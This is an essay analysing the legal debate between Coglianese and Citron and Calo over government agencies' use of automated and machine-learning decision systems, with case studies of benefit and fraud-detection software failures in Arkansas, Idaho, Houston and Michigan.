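# Coglianese versus Citron and Calo on automated decisions by government agencies

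## The authors, their main texts and the legal rules in dispute

Agencies such as the Social Security Administration and state welfare offices do much of the work of American government, using power that legislatures delegate to them. Cary Coglianese, who teaches law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that existing law largely allows agencies to use machine learning to decide individual cases and even to help make general rules, and that doing so may improve how they govern. Danielle Citron and Ryan Calo, law professors at the University of Virginia and the University of Washington, respond that automation has already denied people fair procedure, and that agencies that automate are discarding the expertise that justifies their power.

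Coglianese directs the Penn Program on Regulation and approaches the question through his research on how regulators work. Citron is best known for her work on privacy and civil rights. Calo, a law professor, also holds posts in information science and computer science, according to the University of Washington's *Ryan Calo, law professor and interdisciplinary researcher, talks about his new book* (2026).

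### Five articles, 2008 to 2022

Citron wrote first, when states were moving Medicaid and food stamps onto automated systems. Her *Technological Due Process* (2008) starts from the distinction between adjudication and rulemaking, which had organised administrative law for a century. In adjudication, an agency decides about a particular person or firm, who gets notice and a hearing. In rulemaking, an agency makes general rules, usually after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. Citron argued that an automated benefits system does both without the safeguards of either. It decides individual cases under rules that programmers have altered, often unintentionally, while turning legal language into code. The public never sees the altered rules, and the programmers have neither the authority nor the training to make policy.

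Citron also expected agencies to increasingly favour policies that are easy to code over those that need judgment. Her evidence for this was slight. She cited a Massachusetts legal-services worker who said that IT specialists had talked officials out of benefits policies that would be costly to automate. She acknowledged that automation saves money and applies a rule the same way in every case. She wanted better quality control and more openness about the rules in the code, and she called these reforms "technological due process".

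*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) concerns a different kind of software, machine learning. Coglianese and David Lehr, then a research affiliate of the Penn programme, assessed agencies' use of it against due process, equal protection, the limits on delegating power, and the duties to give reasons and be transparent. They concluded that it fits "comfortably" within all of these. They described their attitude as "measured optimism" and warned agencies not to apply algorithms "cavalierly", even where the law would let them. Few agencies had adopted machine learning by then, so the article is mostly a prediction of what courts would accept.

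In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), Coglianese went further, arguing that responsible automation could serve administrative law's aims of expert decisions and democratic accountability better than the present system does. Responsible automation here means systems that agencies have properly trained, audited and tested, and whose goals match what the legislature asked for. Lawyers built much of administrative law to control the discretion of officials, who can shirk, play favourites or take bribes. A machine-learning system optimises for the goal its designers gave it and has no interests of its own. Coglianese thought an automated state might lack empathy, and he proposed that courts consider a right to human empathy rather than a right to a human decision.

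In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) moved the criticism from procedure to the reason agencies exist. On the standard account, Congress may hand power to agencies because the world is too complicated for legislators, and agencies can develop expertise and respond flexibly. Calo and Citron pointed to officials who had admitted, some of them in court, that they did not understand the software deciding people's cases. Their legitimacy argument is that such an agency is "throwing away expertise, discretion, and flexibility with both hands", and with them the case for its own authority. They blamed the turn to automation largely on a hostile political climate and thin resources. They recommended that agencies choose tools that strengthen the reasons for having agencies, and did not want to dissolve agencies or keep technology from them.

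Both 2021 articles appeal to expertise but define it differently. Coglianese considers an agency more expert when its decisions become more accurate, whatever produces them. Calo and Citron attribute expertise to officials who understand the problem, can adjust to an unusual case and can explain their decisions. An agency could therefore buy an accurate system from a vendor and still lack expertise in their sense. Error rates alone will not settle this disagreement, although a system that is both opaque and wrong fails on either view.

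In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Alicia Lai argued that machines should be compared with human decision-making. Human decision-making, they said, is itself a kind of algorithm, prone to fatigue, prejudice and groupthink, and far from transparent. They asked officials to decide case by case whether a task meets the preconditions for machine learning and whether the system would demonstrably improve on current practice.

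### A disability claim from application to appeal

When a warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies to the Social Security Administration for disability benefits, the agency can decide the claim only because Congress gave it the power to. The Constitution gives the power to make laws to Congress, so when Congress delegates, it must supply an *intelligible principle*, a standard to guide the agency. The statute here does this by defining disability as, roughly, a medical condition that prevents substantial work and that doctors expect to last at least a year or end in death.

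That definition leaves some questions open, such as how much a claimant's age or schooling should count. The agency can settle those questions for everyone by rulemaking. The worker may comment on the proposed rule, but once it is final she cannot reargue it at her own hearing. People give up the chance to contest a policy in their own case because they had a chance to contest it in public beforehand, which is why Citron cares so much about who writes the rules in the code.

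An official then reads the worker's medical file and applies the rules to her, which is adjudication. Suppose she wins, but two years later the agency reviews the file, concludes that she has recovered and moves to stop the payments. *Due process* is the constitutional duty to give notice and a chance to be heard before government takes life, liberty or property. It protects her most clearly at this stage, since courts treat benefits that a person already receives as a form of property. A letter announcing only that payments will end does her little good, because she cannot dispute what the agency relied on unless she knows what it was.

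How much of a hearing she gets, and when, depends on the interests at stake. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court gave welfare recipients an oral hearing before a neutral decision-maker before their payments stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits, the Court allowed the agency to stop payments first and hold the full hearing later. It reached that result by weighing three things, which lawyers now call the *Mathews test*:

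- the private interest, here the worker's income;
- the risk of a mistaken decision, and how far more procedure would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that more procedure would take.

Coglianese thinks automation does well on this test because it could reduce errors at lower cost. Citron fears that, under the same test, the worker would not get an expert witness to explain what the software did, because such witnesses are expensive. She also doubts that the hearing would correct much without one, because hearing officers are subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output even when it is wrong.

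If the worker loses at the hearing, she can go to court. Judges usually review the agency's reasoning rather than decide the matter afresh. Under *arbitrary-and-capricious review*, the general standard in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, they ask whether the agency gave adequate reasons. An agency loses if it ignored an important part of the problem or if its explanation contradicts its evidence. (In Social Security appeals, a separate statute has judges ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the decision. The arbitrary-and-capricious test would apply if the worker challenged the regulation behind the decision.) Under either standard, the agency has to connect its evidence to its result, and software can make that connection hard to show.

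### Rule-based systems and machine learning

How hard it is to trace a decision depends on the software. In a *rule-based system*, people write the instructions, such as "stop the payment if monthly earnings exceed a set amount." Errors usually occur because a rule was badly translated into code, and a programmer can in principle find the faulty line. In practice, the system may not have recorded how it reached the decision. Citron reported that the automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas kept no record of the facts and rules behind each step.

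*Machine learning* is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions, without people writing each rule. Coglianese sketches how it might handle a disability claim. The system would use the claimant's electronic medical records to calculate whether she meets a specified probability threshold for benefits. Its designers supply past data and an *objective function*, a goal stated in mathematical terms, such as disagreeing as rarely as possible with a panel of medical experts. The software then determines how to combine thousands of details to meet that goal. Its designers can explain the goal and the general method, but they often cannot say which fact led the system to deny a particular claimant benefits.

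Coglianese's remedy is *validation*, or testing whether a system does what its designers built it to do. An agency could run the software on randomly selected cases that officials also decide as usual, then have human experts examine the cases where the software and the officials disagree. He compares this to a food inspector's use of a thermometer, where the inspector must show that it reads temperatures accurately but need not explain how it works.

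Part of the dispute arises because the two sides discuss different kinds of software. Citron complained in 2008 that programmers change rules as they code them. That complaint does not apply exactly to machine learning, where nobody writes the rules, although whoever picks the objective function is also making policy. Coglianese's case for validated machine learning, meanwhile, does not defend rule-based systems that no one tested. This explains the differences between the 2008 and 2017 articles better than it explains the 2021 dispute, because Calo and Citron's later examples range from crude name-matching for the federal No-Fly List to systems that their own creators cannot explain, and the legitimacy argument applies to any software that officials do not understand.

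None of the five articles took chatbots as its main subject. Coglianese turned to them in March 2026, in *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence*, published in The Regulatory Review. He repeated that agencies may lawfully rely on a validated AI tool, in theory even for help with policy decisions, and added that an agency that deliberately refused to use a tool proven superior would almost certainly be acting arbitrarily. But he did not extend this argument to large language models such as ChatGPT, which produce answers by predicting likely strings of words. ChatGPT recommended to him that the Environmental Protection Agency lower its ozone limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. He wrote that the agency could not lawfully adopt that limit just because the chatbot recommended it. A system that decides thousands of similar claims can be validated by counting how often it is right, but the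 agency sets basically one national standard per pollutant, so a one-off answer can't be validated that way. Officials would still have to compare the alternatives and forecast their effects, as they do now. At least in rulemaking, this leaves today's chatbots a much smaller role than the phrase "regulating by robot" suggested.

Citron and Calo have kept their position but now give more attention to its constructive side. In *Law and Technology*, an Internet Archive podcast conversation about Calo's 2025 book, Citron recalled that Calo had pushed her to ask which new values technology could serve as well as which old ones it endangers, and gave easier courtroom translation as an example. She added that she would not go as far as colleagues who want to ban facial recognition. Calo mentioned a later paper in which he favours computer modelling in policymaking. He told Hendrix (2025), in *Ryan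 Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology*, that he objects to the "reflexive acceptance" of whatever technology the market delivers.

### How far federal agencies now use AI

When these authors were writing in 2021, the best count of federal agencies using or planning to use AI came from a 2020 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. It found that 64 agencies, 45% of those canvassed, had planned, piloted or adopted AI or machine learning. The federal government now publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition, which the White House budget office (OMB) completed in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption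 across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, using a larger 2024 total.

Neither percentage reliably measures growth. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that the increase probably reflects better reporting, real new uses "and also NASA", which went from about 18 listed uses to 425. Nearly 60% of the uses whose stage is known were pilots or at an earlier stage. The inventory also omits the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which are exempt, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report common commercial products in consolidated form.

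Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", meaning that the AI's output serves as the principal basis for an outcome. These matter more than the total for the argument between Coglianese and his critics, though the group is mixed. The Department of Veterans Affairs' 215 high-impact uses include a voice bot for its call centres. The Social Security Administration reported 17 uses that support service delivery and benefits processing, about half its list. The inventory does not include the number of claims that software decides alone. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about testing, monitoring, appeals or other safeguards. Agencies may have done this work without documenting it, but Coglianese's case for automation depends on their being able to show that they did.

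AI's everyday use in rulemaking is more modest. Coglianese told a July 2026 panel that agencies use it to sort the thousands of public comments some proposals attract, work that contractors once did by photocopying the letters and clipping them into piles, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026). Staff cuts may push agencies to rely on AI more than their legal advisers would choose. In October, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said the cuts made keeping a human in the loop "untenable", according to Will's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (2026).

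## Legal analysis: whether existing law permits automated decisions

### Due process

An agency that fully automates routine decisions must still satisfy due process. Coglianese expects automated systems to pass the *Mathews* test "quite easily" because he thinks they will usually make fewer mistakes and cost less.

Coglianese and Lehr were more careful in 2017. They collected the error rates that judges had discussed in earlier cases. In *Mathews* itself, the agency's reviewers had reversed 3.3% of decisions on appeal, which the Supreme Court considered low. Another court accepted 4.4%, and courts have rejected rates around 50%. Judges have disagreed about rates in between. One court called 19% a "slight" risk, while a dissenting Supreme Court justice treated 12% as high. Coglianese and Lehr guessed that a system with an error rate below 5% would be legally safe. But most of these figures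 count reversals, and many people with good claims never appeal, so the true error rates are probably higher. A developer's error rate on test data measures something else. To learn how it relates to the reversal rate, an agency would have to run the software for a while and give people time to ask for a hearing before ending their benefits. Coglianese and Lehr also conceded that *Goldberg* might still rule out machine learning for state welfare benefits, which are much of what Citron was writing about.

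Citron argues that people whose cases go wrong need to know what to dispute, which is difficult when an agency's notices conflict. One Colorado family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months. People may also need an expert to examine the program, and she thinks the *Mathews* test works badly for this because judges developed it for procedures whose cost recurs. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), for example, the Court declined to require full evidentiary hearings for short school suspensions because schools would have had to pay for one every time. Examining a program is a large but one-time expense, and the correction then helps everyone whose case the program decides.

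Suppose that a review of the code costs $50,000, the claimant stands to lose a $5,000 benefit, and the same coding error has affected 2,000 people. A judge who considers only her case would refuse the review, even if it were certain to find the error, because it costs ten times what she could lose. If the judge considers everyone affected, $10 million in benefits is at stake (2,000 × $5,000), and the review is worth ordering if it has more than a 0.5% chance ($50,000 ÷ $10 million) of leading to a correction.

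Reviewing the program helps other claimants only if the error is in the code, not if a caseworker typed one claimant's income wrongly. The fault also lies less in the *Mathews* test than in applying it narrowly. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court told judges to assess procedures by the generality of cases, which gives a lawyer grounds for counting all 2,000 people, especially in a class action. Citron herself asks courts to recalibrate the calculation, not to abandon it.

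Coglianese and Lehr nearly agree with Citron about expertise. They accept that few claimants, lawyers or hearing examiners could question a machine-learning system effectively. They suggest a body of neutral statistical experts or, more likely, a public rulemaking with peer review before the agency starts using the system. Either would spread the cost of expertise over many cases, as Citron wants.

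Citron thinks agencies can't defend coding errors as unforeseeable accidents, because programming mistakes are common and officials should expect them. An agency might try this defence under *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), under which someone who loses property through an official's unforeseeable carelessness can sue for damages afterwards but has no right to an earlier hearing.

### A human decision or human empathy

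Coglianese thinks even a perfectly accurate system would leave out listening and concern, and he concedes that the *Mathews* test is "almost entirely devoid" of attention to them. People at a hearing get to tell someone what has happened to them, and this affects whether they accept the outcome. Under his proposed right to human empathy, courts would ask whether some interests are serious enough that an agency must offer human contact and help alongside its automated process. He argues that a right to a human decision would go too far, because the public would have to accept all the flaws of human judgment to keep one of its virtues.

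European law already has something like the stronger right. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In the United States, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community.

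The University of Chicago law professor Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), looked for a principle that would justify such a right. He considered four:

- human decisions might be more accurate across the population;
- people might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons;
- machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned, or too little tailored to the individual;
- machine decisions might harm third parties.

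Aziz Huq's "A Right to a Human Decision" finds no sound basis for a general right to a human decision. Huq also doubts that the line between human and machine decisions is sharp, since people design and train the machines. He sees a demand for a human decision as a demand about when a person should step in. He prefers a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court, as the answer to most worries about due process, privacy and discrimination.

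Huq's example of Catherine Taylor shows what this might miss. Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only when one person looked into it. Even a well-calibrated system will make some mistakes like this. A sympathetic official with no power to change the result wouldn't have helped her much. She needed someone who could check the record and overrule the automated result. That is less than a right to have a human decide every case from the start, but more than Coglianese's right clearly guarantees.

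### Rules that programmers rewrite

Citron's main example of programmers changing the law as they code it is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which handled Medicaid, food stamps and other benefits. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into it. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer under income and asset limits that no law authorised. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, in violation of state law. The system also gave food stamps to college students who weren't entitled to them. It made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions, and caseworkers resorted to entering fictitious data to get around it.

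Citron argues that these errors were legally new rules, even if nobody intended them to be. She cites an appeals court decision that an agency had adopted a rule because it had followed a supposedly non-binding policy in about 292 of 300 cases. By that reasoning, a mistake that a computer applies to every applicant is also a rule, and the state should have published it and taken public comments. But the Administrative Procedure Act defines a rule as a statement "designed to" implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy, which is a difficulty for her argument because nobody designed most of Colorado's errors.

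Citron had earlier called the 900 rules incorrect, but in 2021 Calo and Citron described them as never having gone through notice and comment. Both descriptions can be true, but they identify different failures. A rule that contradicts the federal Medicaid statute is unlawful even if it has gone through notice and comment. Colorado mostly needed testing, though publishing the rules might still have helped, because a legal-aid lawyer could have caught some of the errors before they affected patients.

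A hypothetical from Citron shows why it can be hard to tell which procedure a person is owed. A sixty-year-old woman who receives food stamps loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can increase her allotment. The Colorado software, which also included a question for caseworkers about whether an applicant was a "beggar", classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have misunderstood the stay with her sister, a programmer may have wrongly excluded anyone who stays with relatives, or the answer about begging may have counted against her. She can't tell whether the cause was a factual mistake, which calls for a fair hearing, or a new rule, which calls for public comment.

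Coglianese and Lehr propose holding the rulemaking on the system itself, so that the public can comment on the algorithm and its settings. For machine learning, this would expose important choices. Designers can often set how many wrongful denials they will accept for each wrongful award, and Coglianese and Lehr acknowledge that an agency could tilt the results this way.

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, of the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies also make policy when they buy software. As Calo and Citron summarise the argument, purchased systems often replace the judgment of policymakers or front-line staff, and a purchase is harder to review than a rule. Outsiders may also be unable to inspect the software. Texas refused a request for the data model behind its benefits system, and its attorney general agreed that disclosure would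 reveal confidential client information. Citron replied that the part of the code containing the rules holds no client information. It is less clear how far this applies to federal agencies, since the 2020 report to the Administrative Conference found that they had built in-house 53% of the AI uses it examined.

### Reasons and the thermometer

An agency that has tested its software and published the design must still give reasons for its decisions. Coglianese thinks a general explanation is enough, as it is when an inspector uses a thermometer reading to fine a food company for storing food too warm. He argues that an agency could name the type of algorithm, state its goal and show that the algorithm meets that goal at least as well as the current process. He relies on *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), in which nuclear regulators had assumed that long-term waste storage would have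 no environmental impact. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption and said that judges should be at their "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

The thermometer is a good analogy for accuracy, but its reading also explains the fine, whereas a software score doesn't explain a denial of benefits. A reading of 50 degrees is itself the reason for the fine, and the food company knows the legal limit and the inspector's measurement and can take its own reading. Suppose an agency tells a disability claimant that the software scored her below the threshold and that the software agrees with a panel of doctors in 95% of cases (another invented number). She doesn't know whether the software missed a scan, gave her back injury too little weight or used someone else's record, or whether hers is one of the 5% of cases in which the doctors would disagree with it.

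Coglianese and Lehr saw this problem. They wrote that it will "seldom if ever be readily discernible" why machine learning produced a particular prediction, so it will be hard to know what evidence would correct a mistake. They give the example of a regulator that shuts down a pipeline because software predicts a failure. The operator may have no physical evidence that the pipeline was safe, and would have to challenge the algorithm instead. Most disability claimants, unlike a pipeline company, can't hire statisticians to do that.

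They also describe charts that show how the predicted outcome varies, on average, with a given factor, but an average across all claimants doesn't explain why a particular claim was denied. Coglianese expects newer techniques for explaining AI outputs to reduce this problem. An official could also write the reasons after seeing the software's score, but those might not be the reasons for the score.

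The precedents Coglianese relies on mostly concern models behind general policies, where the public needs to know why the agency chose one policy over another. The law requires more for individual claims. Due process requires a notice that lets people contest the decision, and the Social Security Act requires an unfavourable disability decision to discuss the evidence and give reasons "in understandable language". A paragraph about the system's goal, design and validation would read the same in every denial letter, so it is hard to see how it could satisfy the Act's requirement.

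Two later Supreme Court rulings sharpen this contrast. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court upheld the approval of a railway in Utah and told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental reviews, repeating the "most deferential" language of *Baltimore Gas*. That helps Coglianese where an agency uses a model to predict the effects of a policy. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) helps him less, because it overruled *Chevron*, the 1984 decision under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now interpret statutes for themselves, though they still defer on facts and policy. A court therefore has to know whether software denied a claim because it misjudged the medical evidence or because it in effect used the wrong definition of disability, and it can't tell that from a score alone.

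### Delegation to software

Coglianese and Lehr think the Constitution allows agencies to delegate decisions to software. Courts have accepted intelligible principles as vague as acting in the "public interest", and an algorithm's objective function is far more precise. Courts have been most hostile to delegation to private businesses, which may use the power for their own profit, but an algorithm has no interests of its own. Officials would also keep the final say, since they could reject a result or switch the system off.

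Coglianese and Lehr give the example of a workplace-safety rule. Officials write several possible versions in advance, and a simulation models how profit-seeking employers would respond to each. The software then selects the version that best meets the agency's goal. They admit that regulators will seldom have enough data for this, because all past data were collected without the new rule in place.

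Calo and Citron doubt that an objective function "bears the slightest resemblance" to an intelligible principle meant to guide officials. They mainly object that Coglianese and Lehr confuse the legal test with the reasons for it. An agency could pass the test by giving its software a precise goal, yet lose the expertise and discretion that justify delegation. This objection applies the legitimacy argument to the nondelegation doctrine, and it works better as an argument about the doctrine's purpose than as a prediction of what judges will do.

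The objective function also raises a narrower legal problem. The intelligible principle has to come from Congress, but an agency or its contractor will usually write the objective function. In *Whitman v. American Trucking* (2001), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot cure an unlawfully vague delegation by adopting its own limit. A precise objective function therefore can't make up for a statute that lacks an intelligible principle, and if the statute has one, the agency doesn't need the objective function to satisfy the doctrine. Coglianese and Lehr's argument works best where Congress authorises the software and specifies what it should optimise, which they accept is the less likely case. Their point about self-interest also depends on public officials setting the goal, because even if the algorithm has no interests of its own, the company that builds it wants to make money.

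The Court has since made a constitutional challenge less likely to succeed. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld the charges on telecommunications companies that subsidise phone and internet service, and kept the lenient intelligible-principle test. It also allowed the Federal Communications Commission to rely on a private company's financial projections, because the commission remained in control. Coglianese and Lehr had based much the same argument on a 2004 case about private radio-audience figures. Citron's worry still bears on whether an agency is in control, since she argues that administrators cannot review rule changes they can't see.

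Statutes may cause agencies more difficulty than the Constitution. Many assign decisions to "the Secretary" or "the Commissioner", and a claimant could argue that this means a person. In 2017 Coglianese and Lehr expected courts to defer to an agency that read its statute as permitting software, though they warned that deference might not last. After *Loper Bright*, the agency has to persuade the judge that its reading is correct. It can still argue, as Coglianese and Lehr did, that officials have always relied on instruments and subordinates. Congress could settle the question by explicitly authorising automated decisions.

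### Data on race

Coglianese and Lehr's riskiest prediction was that agencies could lawfully include race in their algorithms' data. Courts apply strict scrutiny, a demanding form of review, when government classifies people by race. In the cases that Coglianese and Lehr examined, race had counted in a consistent direction, as when the University of Michigan gave applicants from certain minorities 20 extra points. They argued that a machine-learning system wouldn't classify people by race in the usual sense, because race would interact with many other variables and might help one member of a group while hurting another. Including race could also make predictions more accurate for minorities, because software that ignores it tends to fit the largest group best. Coglianese repeated the prediction in 2021, with the qualification "at least if that doctrine does not change much over time".

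The law changed in 2023, when the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The Court held that race may never count against an applicant or operate as a stereotype. It reasoned that race does count against people if more members of their group would be admitted without it. A benefits claimant could use the same reasoning if someone reran the software without the race variable. If she would have received the benefit in that run, she lost it because of race, and the Court would probably reject the defense that the variable had helped someone else of her race.

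Coglianese and Lehr's fallback argument, that aims such as public health or market stability might justify using race under strict scrutiny, also looks weaker. The Court said that, outside higher education, its precedents had recognised only two interests strong enough to justify using race: remedying specific, unlawful past discrimination and preventing imminent danger in prisons. The ruling did not concern algorithms, so the question remains open, but a cautious agency would now leave race out of the decision. It could do so even if the results then differed by race, because unequal results do not violate the Constitution without discriminatory intent. The agency would lose whatever accuracy the use of race had added for minority claimants.

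## Court cases: how automated systems failed and what that says about agencies

Agencies have rarely had to defend machine learning in court, but several states and a school district have had to defend other automated systems, and they mostly did badly. Calo and Citron base their 2021 argument largely on these lawsuits, especially four of them.

### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for carers so that disabled Medicaid recipients can live at home instead of in a nursing facility. Until 2016 a nurse interviewed each person, filled in a 286-question survey and set the hours of care, up to 56 a week. The state's Department of Human Services then replaced the nurse's judgment with an algorithm licensed from InterRAI, a nonprofit coalition. The algorithm sorted people into tiers that determined their hours. Officials expected it to cost less and, unlike nurses, not to favour some people over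 others.

Kevin De Liban, a legal-aid lawyer, sued on behalf of residents whose care had fallen by 43% on average. The algorithm recorded an amputee as having no foot problems. It gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same hours as someone with quadriplegia alone, although the department's regulations required it to consider severity. At trial, De Liban asked Brant Fries, who had written the algorithm, to check by hand the result for one plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs. Fries found a mistake that nobody at the department had noticed, and admitted that there were probably others.

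According to Calo and Citron, the federal judge in *Jacobs* barred the department, on due process grounds, from automating these decisions until it could explain the reasons for them. In *Ledgerwood*, a state judge stopped the system in 2018 because the department had not told the public during its rulemaking that software would replace the nurses' judgment. The department responded with an "emergency" rule meant to excuse it from the rulemaking requirements, and the judge held it in contempt.

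The officials could have understood the algorithm. Its code was 17 pages long, and De Liban worked out what it did by comparing the code and its handbook with the cases of more than 150 people who had come to him for help.

### Idaho's budget tool

Idaho's health and welfare agency built its own tool, without a vendor, for allocating home care to disabled Medicaid recipients. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked why its clients had lost care, the agency still refused to explain, saying the formula was a trade secret.

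The evidence in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) showed that more than 18% of the records behind the tool contained "incomplete or unbelievable information". The agency had adopted the tool knowing that up to 15% of recipients would get too little money, and never checked how many did. When lawyers questioned the employees who had worked on it, each said that somebody else was responsible.

According to Calo and Citron, the federal court found two violations of due process. The tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of their benefits arbitrarily, and the notices gave no reason for the cuts, so nobody could dispute them. The court did not forbid the agency to use a formula, but it urged the two sides to agree on improvements and regular testing, and wanted an appeals process that could correct the remaining errors. Coglianese asks agencies to do much the same testing.

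### Teacher scores in Houston

From 2011, a Houston school district used software from the company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had raised pupils' test scores, compared with the state average. The district first used these estimates to award bonuses and later to decide whose contracts to end. By 2014 it had "exited" about a quarter of the teachers it rated ineffective.

Teachers could not recalculate their scores because SAS kept the method secret. The district had never audited the method. The scores also depended on one another, so a mistake about one teacher could change the score of every other teacher in the district.

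In 2017, the judge refused to dismiss the teachers' procedural claim, which was about being able to check their scores, and the district settled before trial. Calo and Citron describe this ruling as finding a due process violation, which goes further than the ruling did. The judge dismissed the claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use, because the Constitution lets government use "blunt tools", so the teachers gained no right to accurate scores. On Calo and Citron's reading, a system could meet that standard by being right a little more than half the time.

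### Fraud accusations in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The agency had spent about $45 million on it and expected to eliminate 400 jobs, a third of its staff. The software looked for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported. It used logic trees, according to Justia's summary of one of the resulting cases, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The system made a fraud finding against any claimant who did not return a questionnaire or who picked certain multiple-choice answers.

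MiDAS also averaged people's wages over each quarter. If a waiter earned $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost his job and truthfully reported no income, the software would credit him with $200 a week and treat his reports of zero as fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed amount, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds without a court order. The agency announced many of its fraud findings through a web portal that people did not check.

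Other errors came from missing records, according to *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a Detroit Free Press investigation reprinted by Government Technology. One man received a fraud finding because staff had scanned his faxed form into a filing system that MiDAS could not read. In April 2014 a judge threw out a finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had correctly reported quitting his job. The agency let the software keep issuing fraud findings without human review until August 2015.

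Calo and Citron put the error rate at 85% in one place and "at least 90%" in another, and they write that the agency's review reversed 64% of the cases. These figures measure different things. The 90% comes from an interim count that the Associated Press (2017) reported in January. The 85% comes from the completed review, which the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

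The 64% figure appears to be a mix-up. Calo and Citron cite Charette's IEEE Spectrum article, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, but its corrected version uses the figure for fraud claims that were under review or overturned on appeal. The figure also matches the state auditor's February 2016 finding that 64% of fraud appeals had ended in dismissal. The August 2017 review reversed 70%, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

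| Share reversed | Number of findings | Which findings |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 22,427 | Made by computer alone and rechecked by January 2017 |
| 85% | 40,195 | Made by computer alone and never appealed |
| 44% | 22,589 | Started by computer, referred to an investigator and never appealed |
| 70% | 62,784 | All the unappealed findings in the August 2017 review |

None of these rates covers unemployment claims as a whole or measures how much real fraud MiDAS missed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The software thus often identified real overpayments but was wrong to label them fraud, since an unreturned questionnaire is poor evidence of intent.

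Investigators did better than the computer alone, though a 44% reversal rate is still terrible. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported partway through the review that averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases that staff had handled. That looks like automation bias, although overworked investigators might have missed the same error even if they didn't trust the computer much.

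The claimants' federal case, *Zynda*, ended in early 2017 with a settlement that required the agency to keep reviewing old cases, send fraud decisions by post as well as email, and delay collection while an appeal was pending. A state appeals court dismissed *Bauserman*, a class action seeking damages, in 2017 because the claimants had missed a deadline. But the case continued, and in July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held by 4–3 that people can win damages for due process violations if state law provides no other remedy. About 40,000 people could now sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). In January 2024, a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

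In 2019, the federal Sixth Circuit let one due process claim proceed in *Cahoo*, a separate suit against agency officials and contractors, because the claimants alleged that they had lost property without adequate notice or a prior hearing. Like the state ruling of 2022, the decision assumed the allegations were true and did not determine whether they were.

### From failed software to illegitimate agencies

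Calo and Citron use these cases as evidence for their legitimacy argument, which has three steps:

1. Legislatures may delegate power to agencies because of their expertise, discretion and flexibility. Courts defer to agencies for similar reasons.
2. The officials in these cases could not explain their software or correct it.
3. By automating in this way, agencies give up the qualities that justified the delegation.

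Citron and Calo distinguish buying software from ordinary contracting. A human contractor can know the subject, make exceptions and give reasons, even if contractors are hard to supervise. When officials buy software they do not understand, nobody can do these things. They write that "[a] Congress of machines has no need for a middle person" and suggest that Congress might then as well buy the software itself.

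The evidence for the second step is strongest in Arkansas, where officials admitted in court that they lacked the expertise to find the errors. The evidence from Michigan is less clear, because officials there refused to say what had gone wrong, which doesn't show that they didn't know. However, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) acknowledged that an ageing system and dependence on its vendor had affected its ability to make necessary changes.

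The same agency had also switched off the automatic fraud findings and had its staff recheck more than 62,000 cases. The staff still knew how to decide unemployment claims, even though the agency had lost control of the software. This suggests a narrower conclusion than Calo and Citron's. An agency that can't explain a set of decisions has a weak claim to authority over them, but it may still deserve its power over the rest of its work.

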